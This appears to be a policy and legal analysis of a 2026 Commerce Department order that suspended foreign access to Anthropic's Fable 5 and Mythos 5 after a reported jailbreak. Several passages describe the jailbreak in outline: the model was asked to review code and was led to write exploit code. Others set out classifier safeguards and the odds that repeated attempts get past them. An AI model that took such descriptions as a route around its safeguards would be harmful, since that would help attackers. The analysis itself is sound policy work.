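In return for having the controls lifted, Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

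The main new safeguard was a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the model. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags harmless requests from programmers more often.

A 1 percent failure rate would be less reassuring against someone persistent. If every attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, a person who made 100 attempts would have about a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might detect the account first. The company also says the rare answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs.

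Anthropic offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quicker warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing for joint research. It also began drafting a scale of jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much more it lets a user do than existing tools do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the technique. An official could use a scale like this to decide when an order is justified, but the companies drafting this one are also the companies an order would bind.

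### Why a ban on some users stopped everyone

Under export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, wherever they are. Anthropic controlled the endpoint and could refuse any request, but did not know users' nationalities. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the order, notes that people sign up with an email address and a form with no question about nationality.

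Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have solved the problem, because the ban covered a French engineer in San Francisco but not an American tourist in Paris. A foreign user could also use a virtual private network to appear to be in the United States. Even a perfect check at sign-up would not have stopped an American from forwarding Fable's answers to someone abroad.

A rough check would still have left Anthropic at risk of penalties. Suppose Heron has 100 million users, of whom 60 million are foreign nationals. If the developer's check wrongly admits 1 percent of the foreign nationals, 600,000 people will keep access in breach of the order. If it also wrongly rejects 2 percent of the 40 million Americans and permanent residents, 800,000 people will lose a service they are entitled to use. Closing the endpoint would end all the prohibited access, so a company facing criminal penalties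 has a strong reason to close it. The official who wrote the order does not bear the resulting losses.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that shutting down the models may also have served a political purpose, since a worldwide outage puts more pressure on the government than a partial one. In principle, Anthropic could have kept serving businesses that certified that only Americans would use the models. But the letter arrived on a Friday evening, and few customers could have checked both their staff and their software that night. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a customer may have built a model into internal tools or agents that send requests automatically, so a foreign employee could be using it indirectly.

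### The letter that imposed a licence on one company

Commerce used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation required for a new regulation. Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to certain buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* calls the tool familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented, because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

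Commerce issued the letter quickly, partly because few people had to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Kessler told a House hearing that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review applications for export licences, so Commerce could impose the requirement more easily than Anthropic could have obtained a licence under it.

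The letter relied on two provisions. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the main rules on exporting civilian technology, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

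The first provision suits the danger better than it suits an order this broad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported abilities in cyberattacks gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it found no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. The government could answer that a ban limited to China would not stop a Chinese agent from opening an account in Canada. That is a reasonable argument for covering more countries, but it doesn't explain why British hospitals and Anthropic's own foreign researchers had to lose access.

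The second provision raises a procedural question. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the law. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what had to happen before access could resume. Two of the signatories, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. The FRONTIER Act would require an order to state the conditions for lifting it, which the June directive did not do.

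### Weights, outputs or any access

Whether the letter was lawful depends partly on what Anthropic was considered to be exporting. A control on the weights, like the one Commerce had rescinded in 2025, would fit the law best but would not have covered ordinary customers.

Another possible target is the model's output. Export rules define technology as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use certain items. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer containing working attack code might therefore count as technology. Targeting output is attractive because Fable could still be used to write emails or summarise contracts. But to obey, Anthropic would have to recognise a dangerous answer before sending it, and the jailbreak was evidence that its filters could sometimes fail. The letter instead named the two models and did not mention particular outputs.

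Anthropic understood the letter to cover any access, which is the broadest target and the hardest to fit within the law. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. To apply the rule to a customer's question, the government would have to show that the model is controlled technology and that answering the question releases it.

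There are good reasons to doubt the second step. Harvard Law Review cites a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer but not the weights or the source code. BIS also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software in the cloud was not an export, and Mayer Brown found all three still on the bureau's website in June.

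Commerce's best reply would be that a foreign company could distil Fable from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that computers run. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison probably understates the risk, because distillation can reproduce a model's abilities without recovering its weights. But distillation takes a very large number of requests, so the risk better justifies limiting each customer's use than banning a single question.

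Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought the letter "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic shut down more than the law required. A vague order backed by a threat of prosecution can lead to this, because the recipient will tend to follow the broadest plausible reading.

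### The Remote Access Security Act and the lawsuit

Congress was already considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access. The House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* on 12 January 2026, mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips through the cloud. Its sponsor, Rep. Mike Lawler, said that under existing rules "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Rep. Lawler's office, *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*, 2026). This suggests that Commerce used a power in June that the House thought it lacked. The bill was still pending when the controls ended.

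The bill would help with the legal problem more than the practical one. It defines remote access as a "foreign person" using an item over a network from a different location. This could include a French engineer in San Francisco using a server in Virginia, so a developer would still have to know each user's nationality. The definition covers access "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". A developer might argue that it is not negligent if a foreign user gets past reasonable checks. If that argument succeeded, it would be safer to obey a partial ban without closing the whole service, but it is unclear from the text whose negligence matters.

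The courts never settled whether access to a model is an export. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers, and that Fable might count as "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court did not rule on the merits. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Shutzer also co-wrote Spencer Fane's critique of the letter that lifted the controls.

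Short orders are often hard to test in court because the affected customer loses most of its reason to sue once service returns, even though the official can still send another letter. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate.

### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, made the fullest public case for the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner had broken through the safeguards separating the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He considered a bypass that let someone operate a cyberweapon plainly serious. The administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks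 said that the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once the company had fixed it.

Anthropic replied in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow. It consisted largely of asking Fable to read code and fix its flaws, and in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this uncovered only minor weaknesses that were already known. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic added that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so if a narrow one justified a recall, companies could release almost no new models.

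Later tests supported most of this. Anthropic found that three other models could identify the same weaknesses. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one of the weaknesses, which Anthropic's first statement didn't mention. But every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who was shown Amazon's report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with what the report contained. An official with the report could have tried the same requests on rival models before sending the letter.

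The government may have been worried about more than this one technique. Tom's Hardware cites a report that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says officials did not raise this in talks about the jailbreak. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports a different reason from another official, that the models needed to stay locked down for perhaps a few weeks while the government strengthened its own defences. By that reasoning, it was a mistake for the order to also take the models away from the people strengthening those defences.

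Kessler said that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce unit, handled such assessments. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Their view is hard to reconcile with an emergency over the old safeguards, unless officials were mainly concerned about theft, distillation or a jailbreak that nobody had yet found.

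The order also had outside defenders. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calls a fast and sweeping suspension the conservative choice, because it stops the export first and leaves the technical argument for later. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do, as Anthropic wanted, and restricting any model with a sensitive ability, even if other models have it too. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread. That approach could, however, cover nearly every advanced model.

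A narrower order would need less evidence to justify it. In the earlier example, a $50 million shutdown that could prevent $1 billion of harm was worth ordering if the chance of real danger was above about 5 percent. If a narrow order costs $5 million and prevents the same harm, the threshold falls to about 0.5 percent. Officials who have only a contested report therefore have good reason to look for a narrow target, as long as acting on it would remove most of the danger.

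### Whether Commerce could have written a narrower order

An order on Mythos 5 almost certainly could have been narrow and still been obeyed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which removed the licence requirement for organisations in an annex "and their foreign national employees", as well as for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then needed to know only which organisation held an account, not the nationality of each engineer using it. It already knew the organisations because it had selected its partners itself.

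The government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos before the launch, so it did not need two weeks to draw up a list. It could have exempted those 111 in the first letter, but not the 50 that Anthropic added later. There is also some evidence that cutting off a single organisation works. Herrera and Nolan report, citing a source close to Anthropic, that officials had earlier asked the company to end a telecoms firm's access to Mythos and that it did so quickly.

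A thief could try to steal passwords from any of the 111 organisations on the list, and in April outsiders had reached the restricted Mythos model using information from a data breach. An official who believed that a foreign group already had access might reasonably have shut off access for everyone for a day or two while Anthropic changed the credentials.

A list would not have worked for Fable 5, which was available to hundreds of millions of people. Commerce would have had to restrict uses instead of users. It could have ordered Anthropic to have Opus 4.8 handle every request to search code for weaknesses until the company had fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic could already pass blocked requests to that model, so it could probably have introduced a crude filter sooner than it could have checked users' passports. Programmers would have lost some legitimate help, but a lawyer summarising a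 contract would not have been affected. This is close to what Anthropic eventually did, and to the graduated measures in the AI Kill Switch Act.

Such an order would have blocked only the requests that the filter could recognise as dangerous. If a second jailbreak disguised a request for attack code as a request for a short story, the filter might let it through. A complete stop also protects against unknown techniques, which is the best argument for what happened on 12 June.

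| How an order limits access | What the developer has to know | Who keeps access | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By nationality | The citizenship or residence status of every user | Citizens and permanent residents who pass a check | High, because everyone has to prove their status |
| By location | Where each request comes from | Anyone who seems to be in a permitted country | Low, but easy to evade |
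| By organisation | Which accounts belong to listed organisations | Those organisations and all their staff | Low, because individuals do not have to identify themselves |
| By use | What each request is asking for | Everyone, for other purposes | Moderate, because the developer has to screen requests |

### What the shutdown cost customers

Companies that defend computer networks lost a tool they had only begun to use. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) also reports a warning from Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, that a ban by nationality could divide security teams, slow their repairs and push people towards less visible ways of getting access. The order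 would have had some of these effects even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans.

Legion claimed that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Legion was seeking an injunction, and Fable had been on sale for only a few days, so it is hard to know how dependent the company could have become. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so many customers probably lost only what Fable did better than Opus 4.8, plus the time spent switching. Customers that had chosen Fable because no older model could do the job could not fall back on those models.

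Customers also had little protection in their contracts. Spencer Fane's lawyers explain that the 18-day suspension was much longer than the brief outages that suppliers usually give credits for, but perhaps too short to justify ending a contract. They advise customers to require notice of any government order, lower fees while a model is unavailable, and a tested plan for moving to another one. A hospital might reasonably want such a plan even if it never expects an emergency order, because it would also help if the developer went bankrupt or had a fire.

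### Identity checks, exemptions and staged orders

In April, Anthropic had already said that it was working with a company called Persona to verify the identity of certain users from a government document and a live photograph. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that these checks would often not establish citizenship, because most American driving licences do not show it and foreign residents can hold them. A passport would be better evidence for a citizen, and a permanent resident would need to show a residence card.

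Checking everyone would create a very sensitive set of records. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* says the company might store a scan of the document, a photograph or video, and measurements of the user's face. Gizmodo reports that Discord, a messaging service, abandoned a plan to use Persona after researchers found that Persona had been comparing people's biometric data with government watchlists. Anthropic says its contract limits what Persona can do with the data and requires deletion. Even so, people who ask a chatbot about an illness or a legal problem may be less frank once their passport is linked to their account.

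A developer could reduce the cost by asking for documents only from users who want the most powerful security tools. If 1 percent of Heron's 100 million users want them, that means one million checks instead of 100 million. An outside checker could also tell the developer whether a user is eligible without passing on the passport, and business customers could vouch for their own staff. None of this would catch an American who passes answers to someone abroad, so the checks would be better suited to slowing casual misuse than to stopping a foreign intelligence agency.

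Exemptions for critical services need less personal information. A developer and the government could agree in advance on a list of hospitals, power companies and security teams, and give their accounts separate keys that stay active when the others stop. Someone would have to keep the list current and decide who belongs on it, which would give officials a way to reward friends. Lutnick's letter of 26 June allowed changes to the annex "at any time" but set out no process for an organisation to apply to join or challenge its removal. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help. The exemption should also depend on the danger, because a hospital that uses Heron to schedule operations does not need Heron's hacking tools.

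Staged orders are probably the most practical of the three. In the first hour, Heron's developer could switch off the dangerous function and stop opening new accounts. By the next day, it could limit the remaining users to an older model, except for the organisations on the list. If investigators then found the danger was worse than they had thought, the official could order a complete stop. If they found that rival models could do the same thing, the official could lift the order before most customers noticed it.

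That sequence would be too slow if a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. In that case, the official should close the endpoint first and reopen it in stages, starting with the accounts the developer can identify most reliably. Commerce reopened Mythos this way, but only after two weeks and without a timetable that customers could plan around. That same month, OpenAI also released new models in stages. At the government's request, it started with a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials.

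Either sequence depends on what a developer's systems can distinguish at short notice. Anthropic could sort requests by account and, less reliably, by subject, but not by citizenship. Officials could ask each large developer now which categories it can block within an hour, and test the answers in a drill. If they had done this before June, those who drafted the letter would have known that Anthropic could not block "foreign nationals" as a category.
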